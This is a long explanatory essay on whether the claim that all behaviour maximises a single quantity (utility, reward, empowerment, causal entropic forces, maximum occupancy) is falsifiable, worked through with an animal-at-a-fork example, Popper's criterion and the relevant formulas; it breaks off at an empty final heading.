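# Can the hypothesis that all behaviour maximises one quantity be refuted?

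## What does it mean to say that all behaviour maximises one quantity?

The one-quantity hypothesis is the claim that all behaviour of some stated class of agents maximises a single quantity. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat, a firm or a robot. To maximise a quantity is to take whichever available action makes it largest. Versions of the hypothesis have appeared in philosophy, economics, psychology, biology and computer science, and critics have often complained that no observation could count against them.

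Pleasure was an early candidate for the quantity. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that pain and pleasure govern everything people do, say and think. Economists later turned to utility, a number that represents how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, and Gary Becker argued in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976) that all human behaviour could be viewed as maximising it. In research on learning machines, the candidate is reward, a numerical signal that an agent receives as it acts. *Reward is enough* (2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise that signal. Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things instead minimise a quantity called free energy, which roughly means avoiding sensory input that their internal model of the world makes improbable. In theories of option maximisation, agents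 keep as many future possibilities open as they can, either by seeking influence over what happens next (empowerment) or by seeking the widest variety of future paths (the maximum occupancy principle of *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022)). *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares the occupancy principle with active inference, an account of action that grew out of Friston's work, as part of an effort to build a general theory of behaviour.

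### An animal at a fork

Suppose an animal comes to a fork. The left branch is a dead end with one dish of food, and the right branch opens into an empty hall with four exits.

An objective is the quantity that an agent supposedly maximises, written as a function of outcomes, states or whole histories. For a food maximiser it might be grams eaten, and for an option maximiser the number of places within reach. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. For example, "turn towards food if you smell it, otherwise toss a coin" is a policy. Many different policies could produce the same single action, such as going left.

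The horizon is how far into the future the quantity counts. It can be a sharp cut-off, say five moves, or it can fade. In the fading version one multiplies each later amount by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the amount gained at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. With γ at 0.9, something ten steps later still counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. With γ at 0.5 it counts for a tenth of one per cent, and the agent might as well ignore it.

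Constraints are whatever limits the choice, such as the walls, the animal's speed and the hours in the day. In Becker's simplest example, time is a person's only resource, and the person maximises utility subject to the hours used adding up to the hours available. Auxiliary assumptions are whatever else we must assume before the theory yields a prediction. At the fork, these include the assumptions that the animal is hungry, knows where the dish is and believes the four exits are open.

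Under these assumptions, the two theories disagree. The food maximiser goes left because there is no food in the hall. If the option maximiser's horizon ends one move after it enters either branch, and the way back to the fork is not counted, the hall offers four options and the dead end offers only one, staying put. In bits, that is log₂ 4 = 2 against log₂ 1 = 0, so the animal goes right. An onlooker might well think it wanted something in the hall. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), simulated agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle look goal-directed, although they have no task and no reward.

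### Something, or one thing in particular?

"All behaviour maximises one quantity" can mean two things. The weak reading, the some-quantity claim, is that every agent maximises something, which may differ from agent to agent. The strong reading, the named-quantity claim, is that every agent maximises the same quantity, which the theorist specifies in advance. The some-quantity claim can be true even if the named-quantity claim is false.

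Evidence against the strong claim may not count against the weak one. If hungry animals keep walking past a full dish of food that they can smell, then animals do not all maximise food, but they may still be maximising something else.

The word "reward" marks a role that different quantities can fill. Because it looks like the name of a single quantity, it is easy to confuse the claim that each agent maximises some quantity with the claim that all agents maximise the same one. In *Reward is enough*, a squirrel maximises the food it eats, while a kitchen robot has a reward of its own. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues set out to settle, also leaves the quantity open. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of some received signal, but doesn't specify what the signal measures.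 If we may choose the signal after seeing the behaviour, the claim can become very easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) provides a recipe, which is to give an agent +1 whenever it does what its fixed policy picks and −1 otherwise.

Becker's view seems to fall somewhere between the two claims. He assumed that preferences change little over time and differ little between rich and poor or between cultures, and that they concern basic things such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. This is close to a single quantity for everybody. But he gave no general formula for weighing envy against health, for example, so nobody could calculate the quantity for a new case from his description alone.

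Option maximisation is more clearly a version of the strong claim. Its proponents can write down the formula before observing any animal's behaviour, which is a good reason to make it the main test case. But they must also choose the horizon and decide what counts as a distinct option, and a theorist who makes those choices after seeing the behaviour is closer to making the weak claim.

### As if, or by a mechanism?

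A claim that an agent maximises a quantity need not describe what goes on inside the agent. The leaves on a tree are usually densest where the light is strongest, much as they would be if each leaf had picked the sunniest place still free. This happens because leaves grow better in the light, not because they choose their positions. Similarly, an economist who claims that firms maximise profit may mean only that firms behave as if they did.

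Milton Friedman defended that reading in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had interviewed businessmen and found that they did not do the textbook calculations. Friedman replied that this tested the theory about as well as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long would test theories of longevity. He cared whether the predictions were right. Becker likewise did not require people to be aware of maximising anything, or able to describe how they did it.

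The bolder mechanism claim is that something in the agent represents the quantity, compares how much of it each available action is expected to produce, and selects the action with the highest expected amount. Some neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring brain activity, have made this kind of claim about utility. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, by the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2012), cites a review by Jack Vromen, who found that the neural evidence was at best consistent with utility theory's predictions and did not show that the brain computes utility.

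Different evidence bears on the two claims. An animal that follows the rule "walk towards the side with more openings" would do exactly what an option maximiser does at the fork. If a recording showed nothing in its brain except a crude detector of openings, that would refute the mechanism claim for this animal but not the as-if claim. A run of wrong turns would count against both, since a mechanism for maximising should affect what the animal does. Hodgson thinks the as-if claim gives up too much to be safe from evidence about mechanisms, because in his view a theory explains nothing until it identifies a cause. Friedman would presumably say that good predictions are explanation enough. We can ask whether the as-if claim could be false without settling that disagreement.

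### Potential falsifiers

The usual starting point for that question is the philosopher Karl Popper's work. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) considers all conceivable reports of particular facts, true or false, which he calls basic statements. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one basic statement, and the ones it contradicts are its potential falsifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the law of conservation of energy as an example. The statement "There is a perpetual motion machine in this region of space and time" contradicts the law, so the law is falsifiable, though nobody has ever built such a machine.

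Being falsifiable is therefore different from being false. Popper considered a theory falsified only when a contrary effect could be reproduced, so a single animal behaving unusually would not refute the hypothesis.

Popper reached his definition of an empirical theory by rejecting easier ones, and his reason for rejecting them bears directly on the some-quantity claim. One easier definition counts a theory as empirical if particular statements can be derived from it with the help of known facts. Even a truth of arithmetic passes that test, because "twice two is four" and "here is a black raven" together imply "here is a raven". A stricter definition requires the derived statement to add something to the known facts. "Every occurrence has a cause" meets this requirement, because if we know that a catastrophe is occurring, we can deduce that it has a cause. That conclusion is new, but no observation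 could contradict it.

"Every action maximises something" has the same form as "every occurrence has a cause". If an animal goes left, the claim implies that going left maximised something, and it would have implied the same about going right if the animal had gone right. Observations can contradict the claim once it names the quantity. For example, "every animal maximises the number of exits within one move" is false if an animal takes a dead end when it knows about both branches and is free to take either.

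Popper was troubled that some theories of his day never seemed to run this risk. He recalled in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that, to the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler, "whatever happened always confirmed" the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his best-known illustration, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save a child. A Freudian can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirection of the same desire into something admirable. Because the theory can explain either act, neither supports it.

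### False, untestable, or true by definition

People often confuse these three complaints. "People maximise utility" is a useful example because any of them can apply to it, depending on what "utility" means.

If the quantity is money, the hypothesis is false. In experiments that Hodgson describes, people could have $10 for certain or a 2 per cent chance of $1,000. Some took the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. Hodgson counts this among a great many results that have refuted the claim that people maximise explicit payoffs.

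If utility is instead something in the person that nobody can observe, the same choice does not refute the hypothesis. A defender can add the assumption that people dislike risk, in which case taking the certain $10 can maximise utility. Hodgson concludes that this version is untestable, because no evidence could refute it. He also insists, against several eminent authors, that it is not true by definition, because people might be maximising nothing, even though we could never find that out.

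The claim that all behaviour maximises utility is true by definition only if "utility" just means whatever a person chooses over the alternatives. It is then true in the same way as "a triangle has three sides". The economist Amartya Sen complained of explanations of behaviour "in terms of preferences, which are in turn defined only by behaviour".

An untestable claim may still be worth having, and it may later become testable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's example was Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which yielded no prediction that could have refuted it until later astronomers worked out how to test it. Something similar may be true of hidden utility, so Hodgson's verdict looks too quick. If we infer a dislike of risk from someone's choice on Monday and hold it fixed, it has implications for their choice on Tuesday, which can show that the extra assumption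 was wrong. Becker relied on this when he assumed stable preferences, so that an economist could not invent a change of taste each time a prediction failed.

### Why one choice settles little

Suppose the animal at the fork goes right, as the option theory predicted. A food maximiser might also go right if it were full, could not smell the dish, or expected better food beyond the exits. An animal with a fixed habit of turning right would do the same. That habit is a null model, one that produces the behaviour without maximising anything. As Friedman put it, if one hypothesis is consistent with the available evidence, infinitely many are.

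Suppose the animal goes left, to the dish. This can still fit the option theory, depending on the horizon, or how far ahead the theory counts options. A starving animal that ignores the dish will soon have no options. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* explains that agents following the maximum occupancy principle avoid states from which no further paths lead, such as death. With a horizon of one move, the theory predicts that the animal will go right. With a horizon of several days, it may well predict that the same animal will go to the dish first. Either turn will fit the theory unless someone has fixed the horizon and checked how hungry the animal is before it moves.

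Repeating the trial can rule out some explanations but not others. An animal that chooses by coin toss turns right half the time, so a single right turn is only twice as probable if the animal is a short-horizon option maximiser. Ten right turns out of ten are about a thousand times as probable, which is enough to reject the coin-toss explanation. They don't distinguish an option maximiser from an animal with a habit of turning right, because both would turn right every time. Swapping the two branches would distinguish them, but an animal that merely likes large rooms would still behave like an option maximiser.

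## What does the theory of future-option maximisation claim and predict?

An animal that likes large rooms and an animal that likes options would both turn right at the fork, but they would behave differently if the large room had only one exit. To find more cases that distinguish option theories from their rivals, we need an exact definition of an option, and researchers have proposed at least three. The resulting theories differ even for a hall whose exits don't always lead where the animal meant to go.

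### Empowerment

Engineers who build adaptive machines usually write a new utility function for each task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one function that would serve any animal or machine. They hypothesised that "there exist a local and universal utility function which may help individuals survive". "Universal" means that the function applies to every species, and "local" means that it requires neither a very long history of experience nor global knowledge about the world. They had noticed that many of the things animals and people strive for, such as status among chimpanzees and money among humans, give them more choice about what to do next.

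The function they proposed is empowerment. It treats the agent's surroundings as a communication line that runs from its muscles to its senses. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by observing the result. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that this line could carry:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses just after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits that S reveals about Aⁿ on average. "Max" is an instruction to try every way of spreading probability over the action sequences and keep the highest value of I. Written out in full, the mutual information is

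I(Aⁿ; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

where p(a) is the probability of the action sequence a, p(s|a) is the probability of sensing s after a, p(s) is the overall probability of sensing s, and Σ adds up the terms for all pairs of a and s.

With n at 1, the formula gives the values already found for the two branches of the fork. In the dead end, the animal senses the same thing every time, so p(s|a) and p(s) are both 1 and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the hall, suppose the animal can recognise the place behind each exit and chooses each exit with probability ¼. Then p(s|a) is 1 for the place behind the chosen exit and p(s) is ¼, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that any choice of probabilities can give.

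Now suppose the floor of the hall is slippery. The animal leaves by the exit it aimed for with probability 0.7 and slides out of each of the other three with probability 0.1. Its empowerment becomes

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.64 bits

which is less than the 1 bit that a dry room with two exits would offer. An empowerment maximiser should therefore prefer the dry room with two exits, while an animal that merely counts exits should prefer the slippery hall. If the floor were so slippery that the animal left by a random exit whatever it did, the hall would be worth 0 bits, the same as the dead end.

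Even without noise, an agent that can perform a hundred actions has no empowerment if it always perceives the same result. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the role of the senses with an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of four neighbouring squares or stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. A fixed box lowers the value nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can push raises the value, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. But a pushable box adds nothing if the agent can't sense it. The theory thus predicts that whether an animal approaches or avoids an object depends on whether it can move the object and perceive the change.

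Empowerment measures what an agent could do from where it is. To predict what the agent will do, a theorist must add a rule, such as "move to the accessible place with the highest empowerment". *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) allows for either the animal's own behaviour or evolution to increase empowerment. If evolution does it, the theory is about which bodies and senses emerge over many generations, and one animal's choice at a fork has little bearing on it. The paper also notes that an object too far away to affect anything within the horizon of n steps does not change the empowerment value. The value can jump once the horizon is long enough to include the object.

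They wanted empowerment to provide preferences "in absence of overwhelming imprinted drives", and did not claim that animals maximise it all the time. They thought it might guide an organism wherever evolution had not yet supplied a more specific drive. A starving animal that turns left for the food therefore doesn't contradict the theory. No other animal's behaviour contradicts it either, unless someone has decided beforehand which drives count as overwhelming.

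### Causal entropic forces

In physics, entropy measures how many arrangements are open to a system. A gas spreads through its container because its molecules have vastly more ways to be spread out than to be huddled in one corner. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the same idea to futures. They considered all the paths that a system might follow over the next stretch of time, and proposed a force that pushes the system towards states from which those paths are most varied:

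F(x₀, τ) = T ∇S(x₀, τ)

In this equation x₀ is the present state of the system, τ is the horizon, and S is the entropy of the paths that start at x₀ and last for a time τ. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of S, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest and how steeply it rises. T, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard the force pushes. The path entropy is

S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path|x₀) ln Pr(path|x₀)

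where k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number from physics, and Pr(path|x₀) is the probability of a path given the starting state. The original has an integral in place of the sum, because the paths vary continuously. If there are N equally probable paths, S is simply k ln N.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, since an upright pole is the easiest for the cart to move to any other angle.

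The third simulation was a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal and was too big to enter a tube that held a small disc. When the force acted on the large disc, it knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the fourth simulation, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle, and a string joined the handles. Pulling worked much better if both discs pulled at once. Although the force acted on each disc independently, the two lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought a third disc within reach.

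These behaviours required a strong force and a long enough horizon. For the pole, the force's energy scale had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon τ had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that causal entropic forces might underlie a general and "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. This suggestion is close to the named-quantity claim.

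The causal entropic force should vanish if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if the horizon shrinks to zero. It should also vanish if the system and its environment are deterministic, because there is then only one path from each starting state. Empowerment can remain high in that case, because it depends on the futures the agent could choose rather than those that chance might bring about. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, where every move succeeds, the agent has almost 6 bits of empowerment but the causal entropic force is zero.

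Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, interpret the same principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about which future an agent will take should give each one the same probability. The probability of a present choice is then proportional to the number of futures it leads to. With four futures on the right of the fork and one on the left, the observer should expect the animal to go right four times in five.

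Mann and Garnett applied this to groups facing two doors, one leading to four futures and the other to one, with no information about which is which. For eight animals, their formula gives a probability of about 17 per cent that all choose the same door, compared with less than 1 per cent if each animal tossed its own coin. Mann and Garnett suppose only that evolved social rules tend to maximise entropy, not that the animals are trying to, so theirs is an as-if claim in the terms of the previous section.

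### Is there any force?

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2018) raises a more basic problem in *Comment*, arguing that Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula gives no force in their own simulations.

In each short time step, ordinary forces shift the system by a definite amount and random noise shifts it by an unpredictable amount, so only the noise makes the path uncertain. If what happens next depends only on the present state, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the average entropies of its steps. If the noise also has the same spread everywhere, each step contributes the same entropy wherever the system is.

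In one dimension, noise with a standard deviation of one unit contributes about 1.42 nats of entropy per step (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A ten-step path therefore has an entropy of about 14.2 nats, whether the particle starts in the middle of the box or beside a wall. Because the entropy doesn't vary with the starting position, nothing pushes the particle to the centre. The same is true of the cart and pole, because gravity affects where the pole goes but not how much noise it receives.

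Kappen considers whether the walls could change this conclusion. If they absorbed particles, a particle that started near a wall would lose some of its paths, and the entropy would depend on the starting point. But then the walls would be responsible for the whole effect. Kappen adds that the particles in all the examples bounce off the walls, which leaves the entropy unchanged because a bounced path is the mirror image of one that carried straight on. This may not settle the matter, since Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, which sounds more like absorption than bouncing. If their simulations did the same, the particle may have moved to the centre because of the way the calculation handled the walls.

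Another possible reply is that some parts of the system are hidden, in which case the entropies of the steps no longer add up so simply. Kappen allows that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. Making the steps infinitely short doesn't help either, because the path entropy then grows without limit. One can fix this only by comparing the system's motion with a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify.

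If the calculation behind Kappen's objection is right, there should be no force on a system with uniform noise and reflecting walls, so a steady drift to the centre would contradict the theory. Wissner-Gross and Freer presented that drift as their first success.

### The dispute over made-up physics

Even if the formula gives a force, someone still has to show that it acts on real agents. In a favourable early account of the simulations, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) remarked that there was no real reason for the particles to obey the force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". He also reported their suggestion that natural selection might favour objects that behaved this way.

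Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernie Davis, an AI researcher, criticised the work in *The New Yorker*. Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that they complained, among other things, that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously look ahead. Davis also thought the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal. He attributed part of the disagreement to a difference between disciplines. Physicists might admire a short equation that produces intelligent-looking behaviour, but he and Marcus wanted theories with explanatory or computational power and, as he put it, "we care very little about parsimony".

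Ball replied that physicists, especially in cosmology and string theory, often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and use the answers to learn which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also thought this rule was well motivated, because physicists already calculate how light behaves by adding contributions from all possible paths.

Ball had second thoughts about his defence of the work after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which he found "rather over the top". The video showed the cooperating discs alongside cooperating animals, and claimed that the software could reproduce complex human behaviours and earn money trading stocks. Ball wondered whether it had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He still regarded the original paper as modest and worthwhile exploratory physics.

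Ball's defence seems right, but if the theory only describes what would happen under an imaginary force, no observation of an animal can contradict or support it. To make it a theory of behaviour, someone must specify which animals are subject to the force, how strongly and over what time horizon. The simulations can't settle this, because Wissner-Gross and Freer built the force into them as an assumption.

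### The maximum occupancy principle

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, so an agent can have a lot of it while doing the same thing every day. The maximum occupancy principle instead requires the agent's actual behaviour to be varied. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024) that the goal is to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are means of staying active.

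They define the return of a path, meaning the total that the agent collects along it, as

R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, which its policy π selects with probability π(aₜ|sₜ). The world then moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ). As before, γ is the discount factor. The weights α and β set how much the agent gains from varied actions and from varied consequences. With α at 1 and β at 0, an action selected a quarter of the time earns ln 4, or about 1.39, and an action selected every time earns ln 1 = 0.

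An agent can't profit by making every action rare, because the probabilities must add up to one. What it can raise is the average return, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the value of a state:

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's action in state sₜ, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state after it takes action aₜ. The paper proves that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions. A less probable path must add more occupancy than a more probable one, the gain must vary smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

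The best policy has an exact form. Define the score of an action as

βH(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′)

which combines the unpredictability of its immediate consequences with the discounted value of the states s′ that it may lead to, where V* is the value under the best policy. The agent should select each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). The best value of the present state is then α times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. Because V* appears on both sides of that equation, one has to solve it by repeated approximation, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the approximations converge on a unique answer.

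This policy makes a different prediction about the fork. Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9, and suppose that nothing further happens once the animal has left the hall. On arrival, the hall is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the dead end is worth ln 1 = 0. The weight of turning right is exp(0.9 × 1.39) ≈ 3.48 and the weight of turning left is exp(0) = 1, so the animal should turn right about 78 per cent of the time. An empowerment maximiser with a horizon of one move would turn right every time, but twenty right turns in a row would have a probability of less than 1 per cent under the occupancy principle with these settings.

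The principle also accounts for self-preservation without a separate drive to survive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as an absorbing state, which an agent can never leave, with a single action, "stay". Its entropy is always zero, so its value is zero. With γ at 0.9, a safe life that offers nine actions at every step has a value of ln 9/(1 − 0.9), or about 22. If an agent faces one fatal action and eight safe ones on a single occasion, its probability of choosing the fatal one is about one in three billion. With γ at 0.5, it rises to one in 73. The agent therefore avoids death more or less strongly depending on its horizon, and an experimenter who knew γ could predict how often it would take a deadly risk.

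Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran several simulations in which the agent had no reward. In one, it moved around four rooms that each held a small source of food, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It wandered through all four rooms when it had energy to spare, and headed almost directly for food when it was running low. In another, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A cart kept swinging its pole from side to side, but held the pole within the angles that kept the cart "alive". A four-legged robot in a physics simulator learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump.

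The weight β matters most when an agent can affect somebody else's freedom. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a lever that opened and closed a fence, with a pet on the other side that moved at random. With β at 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because working the lever was just another action. Raising β to 1 made it leave the fence open nearly all the time, because a roaming pet made the next state less predictable. They describe this as a basic form of altruism, but it could equally be a preference for unpredictability, since the agent would gain just as much from anything else that moved unpredictably.

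The theory needs a list of actions as well as values for the weights. Suppose an observer divides "staying put" in the dead end into sitting, standing, lying down and scratching. The dead end now has four actions, and under the same settings the occupancy principle no longer predicts a preference for either branch. Relabelling alone would not change the animal's empowerment, because action sequences with the same perceived result count as one option. But empowerment would rise if the animal's sensors distinguished the four actions.

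### One family of theories?

Alex Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that empowerment, the occupancy principle and active inference all describe an agent that maximises entropy under some constraint.

For empowerment, this follows from another way of writing the mutual information, which Kiefer uses to compare the theories:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

The first term is the variety of what the agent observes. The second is the variety that remains once we know what the agent did, which is the part it doesn't control. The agent therefore seeks only variety that it can control. In the slippery hall the first term is 2 bits and the second is about 1.36, and the difference is the 0.64 bits calculated earlier.

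The occupancy principle uses the same two terms as empowerment but can add the second instead of subtracting it. With α at 1 and β at −1, the slippery hall is worth 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits, which equals its empowerment. With β at 0 it is worth 2 bits, the same as a dry hall, and with β at 1 it is worth 3.36 bits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β approximates empowerment, though Kiefer thinks this departs from the spirit of their principle.

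Causal entropic forces also belong to the family. Kiefer cites a result by Stas Tiomkin and colleagues, who generalised empowerment by varying when the agent acts and when it observes. If the agent acts only at the first step, the generalised formula corresponds to a version of causal entropic forcing in which the agent controls the initial kick.

In active inference, the constraint is that the agent's observations should fit its model of the world, which includes the conditions in which it normally lives, such as a healthy body temperature. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that agents minimising expected free energy, the quantity that usually guides action in this theory, settle on a deterministic policy. Kiefer replies that a fuller version of active inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's policies. In his view, the main remaining difference is that active inference has an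 explicit constraint, while the occupancy principle appears to have none.

Kiefer thinks that the occupancy principle still has a constraint, hidden in its treatment of death. A real corpse decays and mixes with its surroundings, which increases the entropy of the whole system. If agents only maximised entropy, he argues, "death ought to be attractive" to them. Death is unattractive in the simulations because the modellers separated the agent's actions from the states of the world and gave a dead agent no actions to choose from. So the maximiser must already be a distinct agent with a repertoire of actions, and must keep that repertoire.

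This objection is strongest when β is positive, because the agent then gains from unpredictable events in the world, which might include its own decay. When β is 0, as in the four-room simulation, only the agent's own actions count, and a dead agent takes none. A defender of the principle could accept the hidden constraint and reply that a theory of behaviour only has to cover things that behave.

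The theories share a form but don't make the same predictions. In the example of the hall, an agent avoids the slippery floor if β is negative, is indifferent to it if β is zero, and seeks it out if β is positive. In richer settings, a longer horizon can reverse this attraction to noise. The claim that agents maximise entropy under some constraint therefore doesn't, by itself, predict which of these behaviours to expect. Kiefer goes further and suggests that all agents maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the entropy of the universe can only increase. Like "every occurrence has a cause", that claim is compatible with anything an animal might do.

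The separate theories rule out some behaviour if someone fixes their settings in advance. The empowerment predictions in the table below assume that the agent moves to the accessible place with the highest value.

| Version | What must be fixed beforehand | What it then forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The number of steps n, the available actions, what the agent can sense, and which other drives override it | Regularly choosing the slippery hall with four exits (0.64 bits) over a dry room with two (1 bit); approaching a pushable box for its own sake when unable to sense it |
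| Causal entropic forces | The horizon τ, the strength T, the noise, and how paths end at the walls | A steady push towards states with less varied futures; any push in a fully deterministic system; if Kappen is right, any push where the noise is the same everywhere and the walls are elastic |
| Maximum occupancy principle | The discount factor γ, the ratio of β to α, the list of actions, and which states are absorbing | Turning right at the fork every time over many trials, when γ is 0.9 and β is 0; often choosing a fatal action over safe ones when γ is high and β is 0 |

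## Can an objective be found to fit any behaviour whatever?

Each theory in the table rules something out because someone wrote down its formula before watching the animal. If the objective may be any function, written at any time, we can find one that fits any behaviour.

### An animal that alternates for no reason

Suppose an animal comes to a fork ten times and turns left, right, left, right and so on. It does this because a switch in its nervous system flips after every turn, not because it is looking for anything.

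An animal that turns left or right on each of ten trials can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. Suppose it produces LRLRLRLRLR. Let U be the function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other 1,023. The animal has maximised U, because no other behaviour could have scored more. If it had turned left on the last trial, we would have given the 1 to that history instead. Because every history has such a function, no sequence of ten turns could contradict the claim that the animal maximises something.

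In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a step-by-step version. Much like the earlier recipe of +1 and −1, it gives 1 whenever the agent does what its policy would pick after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. If the policy is "start left, then turn the opposite way from last time", the animal scores ten out of ten. An animal that repeats a turn once and then goes back to alternating scores nine, and one that always turns right scores zero.

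The step-by-step function also covers situations that never arose. If an experimenter had blocked the left branch on the fifth trial, this function would score a left turn highest on the sixth, while the single-history function would give 0 whatever the animal did from then on. But the step-by-step function has to be changed for agents that can die. A policy that walks off a cliff at the third step collects three points, and an agent that deviated once and lived for a hundred steps might collect more. Giving no points after the first deviation solves the problem.

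Shah was responding to the inference, drawn from coherence arguments, that a very intelligent machine would maximise a utility function and therefore be goal-directed. According to these arguments, if an agent breaks the rules of expected utility theory, some other strategy would sometimes do better than the agent's and never do worse. Shah replied that every policy maximises some utility function, including policies that nobody would call goal-directed. A measure of goal-directedness therefore needs a comparison. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward than from choosing a policy at random.

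The function U doesn't help us predict anything. The description "it alternates" already implies that the animal will turn left on the eleventh trial. We would have to know the animal's policy to extend U to that trial, and the policy alone would give us the prediction. An animal that alternates ten times and then always turns right also has a function, which fits the first ten turns equally well. If we expect the alternation to continue, it is only because we favour simple rules.

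Nobody offers U as a serious theory, but people make milder versions of the same move. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, discusses innovators, whose expected payoff is typically negligible or slightly negative. One could add a "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to the payoff until innovation is the best choice. Glukhov objects that it then seems impossible to identify what innovators maximise, or how they know they are maximising it.

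An animal that chooses at random at the fork is slightly harder to fit. Its expected score is an average over the histories it might produce, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A random policy can therefore tie for the highest expected score but can't beat every other policy. (This limit doesn't apply to the maximum occupancy principle, because its return depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on what happens.) But a tie is enough for the animal to count as maximising something, and it is easy to construct an objective that produces one.

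### A quantity that everything maximises

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper about working out an agent's reward from its behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that every policy is optimal if the reward is the same whatever the agent does. For example, if every step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy has a total reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, as long as the agent can't end the process early. If every step gives a reward of 0, the total is 0 even if the agent can end the process early. The alternating animal, the coin-tosser and a starving animal that ignores its food therefore all maximise a reward that is always zero.

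"Every agent maximises zero" has the form of a named-quantity claim, since it specifies one quantity in advance for all agents, yet no observation could contradict it. To be refutable, a claim must name a quantity that some available actions produce more of than others do. Empowerment meets this condition at the fork, where the two branches offer 2 bits and 0 bits. If Kappen is right, the path entropy of Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle does not, because it is the same everywhere in the box.

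One way to exclude the zero reward is to look for the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This is only a convention, though a sensible one, because the behaviour fits the zero reward just as well.

### Goals and mistakes

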